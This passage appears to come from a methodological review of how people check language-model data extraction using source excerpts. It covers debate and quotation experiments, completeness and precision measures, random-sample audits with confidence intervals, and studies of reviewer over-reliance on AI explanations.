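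Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, used multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese students. Their software picked the one sentence in each passage that best supported a given answer, and people answered from the question, the options and that sentence alone. They chose a particular wrong answer 15.8% of the time when shown no sentence, and 31.1% of the time when shown the sentence picked to support it. On a second set of questions, about dialogues, the largest increase was from 28.4% to 38.7%. The wrong options were easier to defend than a random wrong number in a trial report would be, because teachers had written them to be plausible.

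Showing quotations for both answers helps, but many errors remain. In an experiment by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022), writers read a story of about 5,000 words and chose up to three quotations for a right answer and up to three for a wrong one. Other people then had 90 seconds to choose between the answers, and could look through the story or click on any quotation to see it in place. People were right 72.3% to 74.0% of the time with the quotations and 62.5% to 70.2% with only the story, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. Adding written arguments to the quotations didn't improve accuracy further.

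People were also 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for each additional quotation beside it. The effect is small, and there may have been more to quote for the right answers. Still, a reviewer shouldn't assume that three excerpts provide three times as much evidence as one.

In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) selected the better readers, gave them up to five minutes and let them abstain. With quotations for both answers, readers were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1%, and abstained on the rest. The researchers then changed the scoring so that readers could expect to gain from answering only if they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to 13.7%, but right answers also fell, to 63.3%. Accuracy on the questions readers did answer rose only from 81% to 82%. They evidently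 had little idea which of their answers were wrong, so telling reviewers to skip anything they feel unsure about may not remove many errors.

An expert who sees only excerpts is more like the judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). These judges never saw the story under discussion. They questioned an adviser who had read it and could show them short quotations that software certified as verbatim. The researchers told each adviser, usually an experienced debater, to defend either the right answer or a wrong one. Advisers defending a wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time, using quotations that would all have passed a check that they appear in the source.

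Judges' accuracy rose from 74% with a single adviser to 84% when two advisers defended opposite answers, even though the judges saw less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). In 52% of the errors with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from the adviser, who had a strong reason to withhold it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with language models as the advisers. People were right 60% of the time with no adviser, 78% with one and 88% with two opposing advisers. When a language model acted as the judge, its accuracy fell as a single adviser became more persuasive, but rose when two opposing advisers both became more persuasive.

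All these results come from unusually hard conditions. The single advisers defended a wrong answer half the time, whereas a decent extraction system is right far more often and isn't designed to win an argument. The questions about stories were also ones that hurried readers tend to get wrong. Selective quotation, like post-rationalization, is therefore mainly a danger for fields that require judgement.

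Reading both sides has also helped people when there was no hidden text to quote from. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, using arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read both sides. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after they read only one side, a change well within chance.

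When language models acted as judges, reading both sides raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. A team that uses a model to review extracted values can't assume that showing it opposing evidence will make it more accurate.

### Why "not stated" is hard to check

A reviewer can confirm from one passage that a report gives the number analysed. No excerpt can confirm an answer of "not stated", so the reviewer has to know which text the system searched, then look through both that text and any text the system left out.

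Systems often search only part of a document. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a system for systematic reviews, gives the model up to the first 400,000 characters of each PDF, which covers most journal articles but perhaps not a long report with appendices. In BatteryLake's case, the paper that describes a dataset may be behind a paywall, or the missing fact may be in a supplementary archive. Zhu and colleagues accept that the system will fill fewer fields in such cases. "Not stated" then means only that the fact wasn't in the text the system could read.

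Scoring also has to account for empty fields. Zhu and colleagues distinguish four outcomes: a correct value, a wrong value, a correct abstention, and an invented value for a field that the source doesn't address. They have no separate category for a missed value, where the source states the fact but the system abstains. The table adds this category and shows hypothetical results for 100 fields.

| Does the source state the value? | Answer from the system | Outcome | Fields |
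|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The right value | Correct value | 48 |
| Yes | A different value | Wrong value | 1 |
| Yes | "Not stated" | Missed value | 31 |
| No | "Not stated" | Correct abstention | 19 |
| No | A value | Invented value | 1 |

Two measures give very different pictures of this system:

- accuracy on filled fields = 48 / (48 + 1 + 1) = 96%
- completeness = 48 / (48 + 1 + 31) = 60%

Researchers usually call these measures precision and recall. An expert who read all 50 excerpts and corrected both errors would raise completeness (recall) only to 61%, because the 31 missed values have no excerpts.

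The share of fields the system fills, here 50%, doesn't show the problem either, because 50% would be a perfect result if the source stated only half of the values.

Published completeness figures can depend on how researchers count empty fields. For three of their five fields, Xue and colleagues follow an earlier convention that counts a field as a success if both the system and the reference standard leave it empty. If that rule applied to every field in the example, the 19 correct abstentions would count as successes and completeness would rise to (48 + 19) / (48 + 19 + 1 + 31) = 68%, even though the system had found no more facts.

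Some systems extract incorrect items more often than they miss correct ones. With the model gpt-6-luna, ReviewPilot had a precision of 74.1% and a recall of 84.1% on 178 papers about epidemics. A developer can make a system that is weak on either measure look good by reporting only the other.

### How much goes missing

Irons and colleagues cite the study of sentencing remarks as evidence that people who check excerpts work faster but miss more. With ELICIT, the reader needed an average of 102 seconds per document, whatever its length. Once a document reached 4,000 words, this was about ten times faster than manual reading. But the finished records contained only 56% of the facts that people had found by reading the remarks in full.

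In this first version, each of ELICIT's five search methods could suggest one passage per field. When each could suggest up to three, recall rose to 78% and the average time rose to 227 seconds. On a second task, labelling online conversations, the same change raised recall from 33% to 75%. On both tasks, accuracy on filled fields stayed close to manual accuracy.

Irons and colleagues describe the participants as more prone to missing key information. Butcher and colleagues, however, attribute most of the missed information to the software's failure to retrieve the relevant passage, which a more careful reviewer could not have corrected by reading the excerpts.

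The exact figures may not apply to current systems, because ELICIT relied on small language models from around 2019 and newer ones would probably find more. The readers were the researchers and their collaborators, and the person who used ELICIT on the sentencing remarks had also helped to read some of them by hand. Those manual readings served as the reference standard, so the study couldn't measure how much a person misses when reading a whole document.

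The system can also leave facts out of fields it has filled. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared the commercial product Elicit with a nursing website's summaries of 20 randomised trials. One person had written each summary and another had checked it. The researchers rated an extraction as "more" if Elicit gave correct information that the human had left out, "partially equal" if some important data were missing, and "deviating" if the information was different or wrong.

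| Field | More | Equal | Partially equal | Deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study objectives | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Sample characteristics | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Participant count | 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Study design | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interventions | 1 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| Outcome measured | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Intervention effects | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

Only 6 of the 140 extractions (4.3%) deviated, so an auditor looking for wrong values would have found little to correct, but 64 (45.7%) lacked something important. For intervention effects, usually the main subject of a review, 19 of 20 extractions (95%) were only partially equal.

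Bianchi and colleagues suggest that some of these gaps may exist because Elicit prioritized different details than the human reviewers did, and a more specific prompt might have produced fuller answers. They ran the extractions in August and September 2024, when Elicit could not read figures. Its developers added table extraction in early 2025. In about 30% of cases, Elicit found correct information that the human summary had left out.

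### Values that no single passage contains

Intervention effects are hard to check from an excerpt, partly because trial reports rarely give them in one place. A report may give the result for each group in a table, the difference between groups in the text and the change over time in a graph. A reviewer who is shown only one of these cannot check the others.

Calculated values have the same problem. If a field records the share of randomised participants who entered the analysis, the value for the invented trial is 118 / 120 = 98.3%, which may appear nowhere in the report. The record needs the calculation and an excerpt for each number in it. BatteryLake's record allows only one excerpt per value, but EviSearch tries to highlight all the numbers used in a calculation.

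The meaning of a number in a table depends on its row label, column heading and any footnotes. If the trial's table had one column for the main analysis and another for safety, the excerpt "Participants analysed: 118" would not show which column the number came from. Figures are harder to excerpt, because a flowchart or graph may contain no text that software can quote.

Fields that hold a list can look better supported than they are. ReviewPilot marks a field as "verified" when it can locate at least one of the field's excerpts in the PDF. A paper might describe four ways a disease spreads, and the field would get the mark if the software found an excerpt for just one. Xue and colleagues warn that a located excerpt may not cover every value in such a field. Labelling the evidence for each item, as in the age-assurance review, would fix this but give the reviewer more to read.

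### Looking beyond the excerpt

The easiest remedy is to show more of the surrounding text. ELICIT has a pop-up window with a longer section of the document for readers who need more than the short passage. But readers have to suspect a problem before they open it, and the error about premeditation happened even though the window was available. A safer design would always display the whole sentence, along with the headings and footnotes for a table. This would help when an excerpt is misleading without its context, but it would not reveal a contradictory table two pages later.

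To find that table, the system can run a second search for passages that support a different value. If the extracted value is 112, this search should return "Participants analysed: 118". Perez and colleagues tested something similar by pooling the sentences their software had picked for each competing answer. With the best selection method, people who read only these sentences, about a fifth of the text, answered 73.2% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 82.3% for people who read the whole passage. On the dialogues, the figures were 83.8% and 93.0%.

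The opposition between the sentences may not be what helped. When people picked out a similar amount of text without arguing for any answer, readers did about as well, scoring 73.5% and 82.3%, so a broader neutral selection might be enough. A search for contrary passages also needs rival answers, which an open-ended field doesn't supply. It will usually return something even when the extracted value is right, and a reviewer who sees "112 completed follow-up" beside a correct 118 then has to work out why the 112 doesn't matter.

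When a system abstains, it can record the text it searched, as EviSearch does. An entry such as "Not stated in pages 1 to 12; supplement not available" also shows what the system could not search. The record shows what text the model received, but the model may still have overlooked the fact, as it did repeatedly in the age-assurance review.

The only direct way to measure what is missing is to have an expert read some documents in full. Butcher and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an extracted dataset also publish error rates from testing a sample, including the rate of missed facts. The expert should pick the documents at random and fill in the fields before seeing the system's answers, because a plausible answer could discourage further searching.

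Suppose the expert reads 20 reports that together state 200 of the required facts, and the system found 120 of them. Its completeness is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points either way. The real margin is wider, because facts from the same report tend to go missing together, for instance when the software can't read a table. The expert may overlook some facts too, so a second independent reader would make the estimate more reliable.

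A team could save time by rechecking only a sample of the "not stated" entries. That would catch values the system missed completely, but not gaps in filled fields, such as the incomplete intervention effects that Bianchi and colleagues found. Sampling either kind of entry only estimates how often the system misses facts. It doesn't recover those missed in documents nobody has read, so if the rate is too high, the team has to improve the system and rerun it, or read the remaining documents.

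## How experts review the output, and what it saves

Suppose a team extracts 20 fields from each of 300 trial reports, which gives 6,000 values. If an expert needs half a minute to read an excerpt and judge the value beside it, checking them all takes 50 hours. The team can pay for the full check, check only the values that look doubtful, or check a random sample.

### What each kind of review allows a team to claim

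Checking every value takes the most work, but it is also where excerpts save the most, because without them reviewers would have to search a report 6,000 times. Afterwards the team can say that a person has reviewed every value, but some values may still be wrong. If 5% of the values were wrong and reviewers caught four-fifths of those, 1% would still be wrong. Reviewers also still have to read the reports to check entries marked "not stated".

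A faster option is to start with values that software has flagged, for example because two models disagreed about them. Software can also flag a value when it can't find the supporting quotation in the source. Reviewers can often settle a doubtful value by reading the quoted passage. If the software flags 600 of the 6,000 values, the review takes about five hours. The team can then claim to have corrected the errors it found among those 600, but it won't know how accurate the other 5,400 are.

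Auditing a random sample gives an estimate of the error rate for the whole dataset, but it doesn't correct errors outside the sample. Excerpts are of limited use in this kind of audit, because an auditor who wants to count missed facts and ignored footnotes has to read the sampled reports anyway. The excerpts then mainly help to explain what went wrong.

### When a model replaces the first extractor

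In many systematic reviews, one person extracts the data and another verifies it. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested replacing the first person with a model in six ongoing systematic reviews. For each of 63 studies, one team worked in the usual way, while another had a version of Anthropic's Claude extract the data and a person verify it. Adjudicators who didn't know which team had produced which values then compared 9,341 data elements.

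The error types and total times in this table come from a talk by Gartlehner (2025), *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*.

| | AI-assisted | Human only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect extractions | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
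| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The AI-assisted team made somewhat fewer errors overall, but the difference in major errors, those that could lead to false conclusions, is within the margin of error. Both error rates are probably slight underestimates, because the adjudicators checked the publications only where the two teams disagreed, and a mistake that both teams made would have counted as correct. An earlier version of the paper, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that using a model "can improve accuracy". The published article more cautiously says that AI assistance may be a "viable, more efficient alternative".

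The median saving was 41 minutes per study, although Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently. The saving also varied by subject. In the review of nerve blocks for pain after surgery, the AI-assisted team was slower, taking 85 minutes per study compared with 60.

These results can't be credited to excerpts, because nothing suggests that the reviewers saw any. The sample prompt in Gartlehner's talk includes instructions to record each item, or to answer "not reported" if the model can't find it, but no instruction to quote the source, and the sample output contains only values. In an earlier talk with the same title, Gartlehner (2024) describes the verifier's task as checking completeness and accuracy, which presumably meant opening the publication.

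Excerpts might have prevented some of the remaining errors. About 75 fabricated values got past the human verifier, and a location check could have flagged any that came with an invented quotation. But missed data was by far the most common error, and excerpts would have done little to prevent it.

This study used Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a plan to repeat the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials. As before, the reviewers will verify values against the study documents, and the adjudicator will examine only the disagreements.

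### Where the time goes

The time a tool saves depends heavily on whose work it replaces. In *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, reviewers tested an older program called ExaCT on 75 trials. Extracting the data by hand took 21.6 hours, and a second person took another 10.7 hours to verify it, for a total of 32.3. Reviewing and correcting ExaCT's output took 17.9 hours. If ExaCT only helps the first reviewer and the second still verifies everything, the team saves 3.7 hours, or 11% of the total. If it replaces the first reviewer, the team saves 14.4 hours, or 45%. Gartlehner and colleagues tested a tool that replaced the first reviewer, so much of their saving probably came from needing one fewer person.

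Once a model does the extraction, checking takes up nearly all the remaining time. *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* reports that each article took 4.5 minutes with the model alone, 64.5 minutes with the model and human verification, and about 240 minutes for people working without the model. The best economic case for excerpts is that they could cut the 64.5 minutes substantially by making values quicker to check, whereas a faster model would save little.

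Even without an excerpt, an extracted value can help a reviewer find the relevant passage. A reviewer given the number 118 can search the PDF for it, which is quicker than reading the report to find out how many people the investigators analysed. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a pilot in which two medical researchers extracted data from trial publications, with a model's output for half of the tasks. The output cut the average time per task from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds and raised accuracy from 80% to 85%. The researchers noted that the output needed checking but helped them find the relevant part of the paper. A fair test of excerpts would therefore compare them with values alone rather than with unaided work.

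### Chart review with a link to every passage

*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York in which reviewers saw the source text. The researchers used a model to recreate part of a research database on bowel disease and cancer. The median patient had 279 clinical notes, so finding a single fact by hand could mean opening many documents.

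An open model, MedGemma 3, extracted each value from the notes and returned it with a quotation and the identifier of the source note. The review interface showed one patient at a time. For each field, it displayed a description, the proposed value and a timeline of notes, so that a reviewer could see, for example, when a non-smoker had started smoking. One click opened the full note with the supporting passage highlighted. Seeing the passage in context guards against some misleading excerpts.

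Two residents, a fellow, and a medical student each reviewed ten patients by hand and corrected the model's output for ten others. The median time per patient was 9.4 minutes by hand and 3.6 minutes with the model. Accuracy was 68% by hand (142 of 207 values) and 89% with the model (185 of 207).

The model saved the most time on fields that can take a lot of searching. Finding the date of diagnosis took a median of 1.08 minutes by hand and 0.22 minutes with the model. For smoking history and type of bowel disease, there was no clear difference. Accuracy improved most for facts scattered across several notes. Neuse and colleagues suggest that people working by hand may stop at the first plausible value or overlook a mention.

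One would expect this result if source links help, but the study can't show how much of the gain they produced. The reviewers received the value, the quotation and the timeline together, and no group received values alone. The reference standard is also uncertain, because one clinician created it and it matched only 81% of the values on which independent reviewers agreed.

A more serious weakness was that the interface gave reviewers no way to see when the model had missed a value. In a separate test of 12 fields, MedGemma found no values for three, including disease location and family history of cancer. Neuse and colleagues want future versions to let reviewers add missing values directly.

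### RobotReviewer's user trials

Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues had tested a similar interface years earlier in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (2019). They used RobotReviewer, which highlighted its suggested sentences in the PDF. They recruited 41 volunteers, most of whom had worked on systematic reviews, and each assessed two trial reports with RobotReviewer's suggestions and two without.

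Volunteers averaged 755 seconds per article with suggestions and 824 without, a reduction of 8%. Soboczenski and colleagues report a saving of 25% (95% interval 8% to 38%), which they estimated with a statistical model that adjusts for each volunteer's usual speed. The model compares times on a logarithmic scale, so a few very long assessments have less influence. The 8% is the reduction in total hours across the study, while the 25% is closer to the time saved on a typical assessment.

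The volunteers kept 91% of the suggested ratings and 62% of the suggested highlights unchanged. Soboczenski and colleagues take the many edits to the highlights as a sign that people were reading carefully. But they had no independent reference standard for the ratings, so they couldn't tell whether an accepted rating was correct or the reviewer had accepted a wrong suggestion (*over-reliance*).

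*Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022) reports a later trial that did measure accuracy. One of the two reviewers for each study received a form that RobotReviewer had already filled in, and the other received a blank one. The trial tested for noninferiority, meaning that the new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. RobotReviewer met this standard, with 88.8% of assessments accurate with its help and 90.2% without. It saved an average of 1.4 minutes, but the 95% interval ran from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes lost. Only 7 of the 15 recruited teams finished, which helps explain the imprecision.

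Savings also depend on whether teams are willing to change how they work. Jardim and colleagues could not compare times with manual assessment because neither of the project leaders they recruited wanted to include it. Their six reviewers accepted 83% of RobotReviewer's ratings and 81% of one another's, but even after seeing these results, they didn't want to change their standard procedure of using two human reviewers for every study. A tool added to that procedure can save only part of each reviewer's time.

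### What a random sample can establish

Suppose an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen values and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hundred checks without an error put the error rate below about 3%, and 300 put it below about 1%. After 100 clean checks, the dataset of 6,000 values could still contain about 180 errors. If the auditor finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

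Wang's 100 records from the species database had no faults, but even if they were a random sample, up to 3% of the database's 5.4 million excerpts, or about 160,000, could fail to support their values.

When the sample contains several errors, the auditor can calculate an interval around the observed rate. The usual shortcut, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small samples with rates near 100%. For the 56 sound records out of 59 in the second TASCopilot audit, it gives an upper limit of more than 100%. Wilson's formula avoids this:

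(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 56/59, *n* = 59 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from 86% to 98%. A developer who reports "95% accuracy" from this sample should also report the interval, because a dataset with 14% unsound records is very different from one with 2%.

Both formulas assume that the checks are independent, but values from the same document tend to be right or wrong together. If an auditor checks *m* values per document, and *ρ* measures how strongly errors cluster within documents (0 for no clustering, 1 if all the values in a document are right or wrong together), the effective sample size is

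*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If reviewers check 200 values, ten from each of 20 reports, and *ρ* = 0.1, the effective sample size is 200/1.9, or about 105. Checking a few values from each of many documents is usually better than checking many values from each of a few.

The same problem affects the study by Gartlehner and colleagues. Their published intervals are about as narrow as 9,341 independent checks would give, but the data came from only 63 studies, with an average of 148 elements each. Even if *ρ* were only 0.02, the intervals should be about twice as wide. Error rates did vary between reviews in the preliminary results from Gartlehner's 2024 talk, where the AI-assisted team made errors in 5.5% of extractions for one review and 13.6% for another.

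### Why flagged records can't represent the rest

Software flags values because they are more likely to be wrong, so the error rate among them says little about the others. Let *φ* be the share of values that the software flags, *a* the error rate among the flagged values, and *b* the error rate among the rest. Then

overall error rate = *φa* + (1 − *φ*)*b*

Checking flagged values reveals their error rate, *a*, but not the error rate among unflagged values, *b*. Suppose reviewers check the 600 flagged values in the trial dataset and find 150 errors, or 25%. If 2% of the other 5,400 values are wrong, the overall error rate is 4.3%. If 10% are wrong, it is 11.5%. Reviewers can't tell from the 600 checks which is the case, and checking more flagged values wouldn't help.

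EviSearch's review queue held 15.6% of the table's cells but 40% of its errors. More than a fifth of the queued cells were wrong, compared with about 6% of the rest. Someone who judged the whole table by its queue would have estimated an error rate about 2.6 times the true one.

A team can get both benefits by checking all the flagged values and a random sample of the others. Suppose the reviewers correct the 150 flagged errors, then check 300 of the 5,400 unflagged values and find 6 wrong. The estimated error rate among the unflagged values is 2%, so about 108 errors remained before the reviewers corrected those six. Wilson's formula gives a range of roughly 50 to 230. With about 900 checks instead of 6,000, the team can say that between 0.8% and 3.9% of the dataset is probably still wrong. (This assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes of their own.)

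Reviewers should choose the sample before looking at the excerpts. If they replace a record because its excerpt is hard to read or its PDF won't open, the sample is no longer random, and the records they drop may well be the ones with the most errors.

### Checking claims about AI

Research on AI includes examples of both detailed review and sampling. *SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can write code that faithfully reproduces a machine-learning paper, which requires a list of what each paper specifies. Models extracted candidate claims, such as a learning rate, a formula or the order of the training steps, from 30 papers, and people reviewed every claim. Each claim came with a label such as "Section 4.1" instead of a quotation.

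Reviewers compared the claims with the papers and accepted, revised, split, merged or rejected them. They rejected about 17% and revised many more. The work took one to two hours per paper. In all, it took 30 to 60 hours for a final list of 1,491 claims, or between one and two and a half minutes per claim.

In the most common faults, models treated experimental results as instructions for the code, split one component into several claims, put claims in the wrong category, or attributed earlier researchers' methods to the paper. None of these faults involved invented text. For one paper on diffusion models, reviewers deleted 6 of the 12 candidates. Four claims described a sampling procedure taken from earlier work, but the attribution to that work was in a separate sentence. The model had copied the mathematics correctly, so a quotation of the formula would have passed a location check, and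 a reviewer who read only that quotation would probably have approved the claim.

By reading the papers, the reviewers also added claims that the models had missed, often from appendices. For one paper, they added ten claims to the initial 32 candidates. They would not have found any of these by only checking the extracted claims against their excerpts.

In a later step, Hu and colleagues had a model score how well AI-written code matched each claim. The model produced 17,892 scores, and people checked a random sample of 200 against the code the model had cited as evidence. They agreed with about 87% of them (interval roughly 82% to 91%). If that rate holds throughout, people would disagree with about 2,300 scores, but checking a sample doesn't identify which ones.

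*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examines whether academic papers that evaluate AI models test outdated ones and then draw conclusions about AI in general. A model extracted information from the titles and abstracts of 18,574 papers, including the models tested, their settings, and whether the conclusion was about a particular model or about AI as a class. At least 14 fields per paper produced about 260,000 values. Checking them all would take more than 2,000 hours, even at half a minute each.

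The two researchers relied instead on a smaller final set of 231 papers. They each coded the fields that require judgement without seeing the other's answers. A language model settled their disagreements by applying the coding rules under Gringras's direction, which makes the reference standard less independent of AI than a purely human one. The researchers also compared the answers of three models from different families on 150 papers, which shows whether the models agree but not whether they are right.

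Gringras and Salahshoor used the 231 papers to correct their estimate for the whole collection. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the model labels 60% of conclusions as being about AI in general. In the human-coded set, 80% of the conclusions with that label really are general, and so are 15% of those without it. The corrected share is then

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 54%

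Their actual estimate was 52.5%, with an interval from 47.3% to 57.9%. A direct count in the 231 papers gave 53.2%.

This method can give a good estimate for the collection even if many individual labels are wrong, provided that the coded papers resemble the rest. Checking each value against its excerpt lets experts correct individual records, but it doesn't show how many facts the system missed.

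Gringras and Salahshoor offer a website where users can enter a paper's identifier and see its audit record. Users can't tell from a corrected average whether that record is right. Gringras and Salahshoor describe confidence scores for the extracted fields but no quotations. A short quotation beside each label would let the paper's authors check the label in seconds.

Quotations would help much less with findings about missing information. Gringras and Salahshoor also had a model search the full text of 4,757 papers for the date of the evaluation, and it found one in 877 (18.4%). An expert could confirm each of those dates from a quoted sentence. For the other 3,880 papers, the model has nothing to quote, and any date it missed makes the field's reporting look worse than it is.

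## Whether reviewers catch the errors

To catch a wrong value from its excerpt, a reviewer has to read the excerpt and notice that it doesn't match the value. Studies of real reviews seldom show how often reviewers do this, because nobody knows for certain which values are wrong. Some researchers have therefore run experiments with known errors and counted how many of the errors people accept.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

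*Trust* is a belief about a system, such as the expectation that its values are usually right. *Reliance* is the act of accepting a value from the system. A reviewer who distrusts the system may still rely on it because a deadline is close. *Over-reliance* means accepting output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting output that is right.

A high acceptance rate isn't evidence of over-reliance. If a system gets 95% of its values right, reviewers should accept about 95% of them.

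Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people respond to wrong answers from AI. They distinguish doubting an answer from checking it, and note that a check can miss the error. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured whether people doubted or checked it. So when participants accepted a wrong answer, it is often unclear whether they ignored the evidence or read it and missed the problem.

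The kind of support shown beside a value may also affect how much reviewers rely on it. A source excerpt such as "112 completed follow-up" gives a reviewer information, while a model's explanation such as "The investigators followed 112 people to the end, so 112 is the number analysed" also recommends a decision. Irons and colleagues draw on earlier automation research, which found that tools that gather information often help people, while tools that make the decision can leave people less able to detect errors.

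### Three ways of checking the same answers

Irons and colleagues tested this distinction on extracted data. They recruited 162 members of the US public to check tables from three news articles about threatened animals. Each table had five fields, so each person judged 15 answers. The extraction system made no mistakes, so the researchers used a model to write plausible wrong answers, then edited them to match the correct answers in format and detail. On average, 30% of the answers people saw were wrong. For example, one article was about feeding the predators of the capercaillie, a Scottish bird, and the wrong answer for the study's location was "Alberta, Canada".

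Each person had one kind of support. A third could read and search the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that shared the most important words with the field and the answer. The rest saw an explanation from a model, which the researchers introduced with "A different AI will check the answer".

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
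| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the extraction system (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Passages cut the time people took by 28% and explanations cut it by 45%, counting only the answers that people judged correctly. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. People with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were right, so explanations seem a weaker choice than their speed and accuracy alone would suggest.

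The averages are enough to estimate how many wrong answers each group accepted. Let *a* be the share of all answers accepted, *c* the share of judgements that were right, *g* the share of right answers accepted, and *f* the share of wrong answers accepted. Then

*a* = 0.7*g* + 0.3*f*

*c* = 0.7*g* + 0.3(1 − *f*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

*f* = (*a* − *c* + 0.3) / 0.6

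The same equations give the share of right answers that people rejected, 1 − *g*, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong, 0.3*f*/*a*.

| Derived from the group averages | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 11% | 9% | 21% |

These derived rates are approximate because they assume that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. They are consistent with the published analysis of wrong answers, in which the explanation group did much worse than both other groups. It was worse than the full-article group by 1.18 standard deviations and worse than the passage group by 1.78. The small advantage of passages over the full article may be due to chance.

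Before review, 30% of the answers were wrong. Of the answers people accepted, 21% were wrong when they had explanations and 9% when they had passages. People in the three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have revealed this difference in error rates.

People rated the explanations no more trustworthy than the passages or the article. Their trust in the system that extracted the answers did differ between groups, even though its answers were equally accurate in all of them. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accepted more answers may have inferred that the system was good, and then checked its answers less critically.

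### Why overall accuracy misleads

Overall accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one. People who saw explanations scored well because they accepted nearly everything and most of the answers were right. If the extraction system were more accurate, they would score even higher by doing the same thing.

Suppose a system extracts 1,000 values, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers make mistakes at the derived rates. With explanations, they would accept 30 of the errors and reject 18 correct values, for an accuracy of about 95%. With passages, they would accept only 10 errors but reject 151 correct values, for an accuracy of 84%. Accepting all 1,000 values without reading anything would also give an accuracy of 95%.

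For an audit, the 10 errors matter more than the 84%. In a real review, rejecting a value usually means opening the document to find the right one, so a needless rejection takes time but need not damage the record. Still, 151 of them would use up much of the time the passages saved. In the experiment, people who had passages or explanations could not open the article, so they could not resolve doubts by checking it.

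### Where the experiment may not apply

For the two simplest fields, the study's location and the technology used, accuracy was about the same with all three kinds of support. For the three fields that held lists or summaries (threats to the animal, the main finding and recommended actions), people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

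People given passages also accepted fewer of the lists and summaries than people given the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest the passage group may have rejected answers when three paragraphs weren't enough to confirm every part. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the earlier evidence that short excerpts often support only part of a complex value.

The participants were lay readers checking popular articles. Experts would probably care more about the data, and they would know things about the subject that a lay reader can't learn from an excerpt.

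The errors may also have been unusually easy to catch from the passages, which software chose separately by searching for words from the field and the answer. An article about Scotland is unlikely to contain a passage that supports "Alberta, Canada", so a careful reader would notice the lack of support. An extraction system that misreads a trial report is more likely to return 112 along with the sentence it misread. Reviewers could well accept more than 19% of errors like that.

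The results also come from participants who looked at the support they were given. If a participant had passages or explanations but opened them for fewer than four of an article's five answers, Irons and colleagues dropped that participant's responses on the article, and they replaced participants who did this repeatedly. A busy reviewer who skips the excerpts altogether would catch fewer errors.

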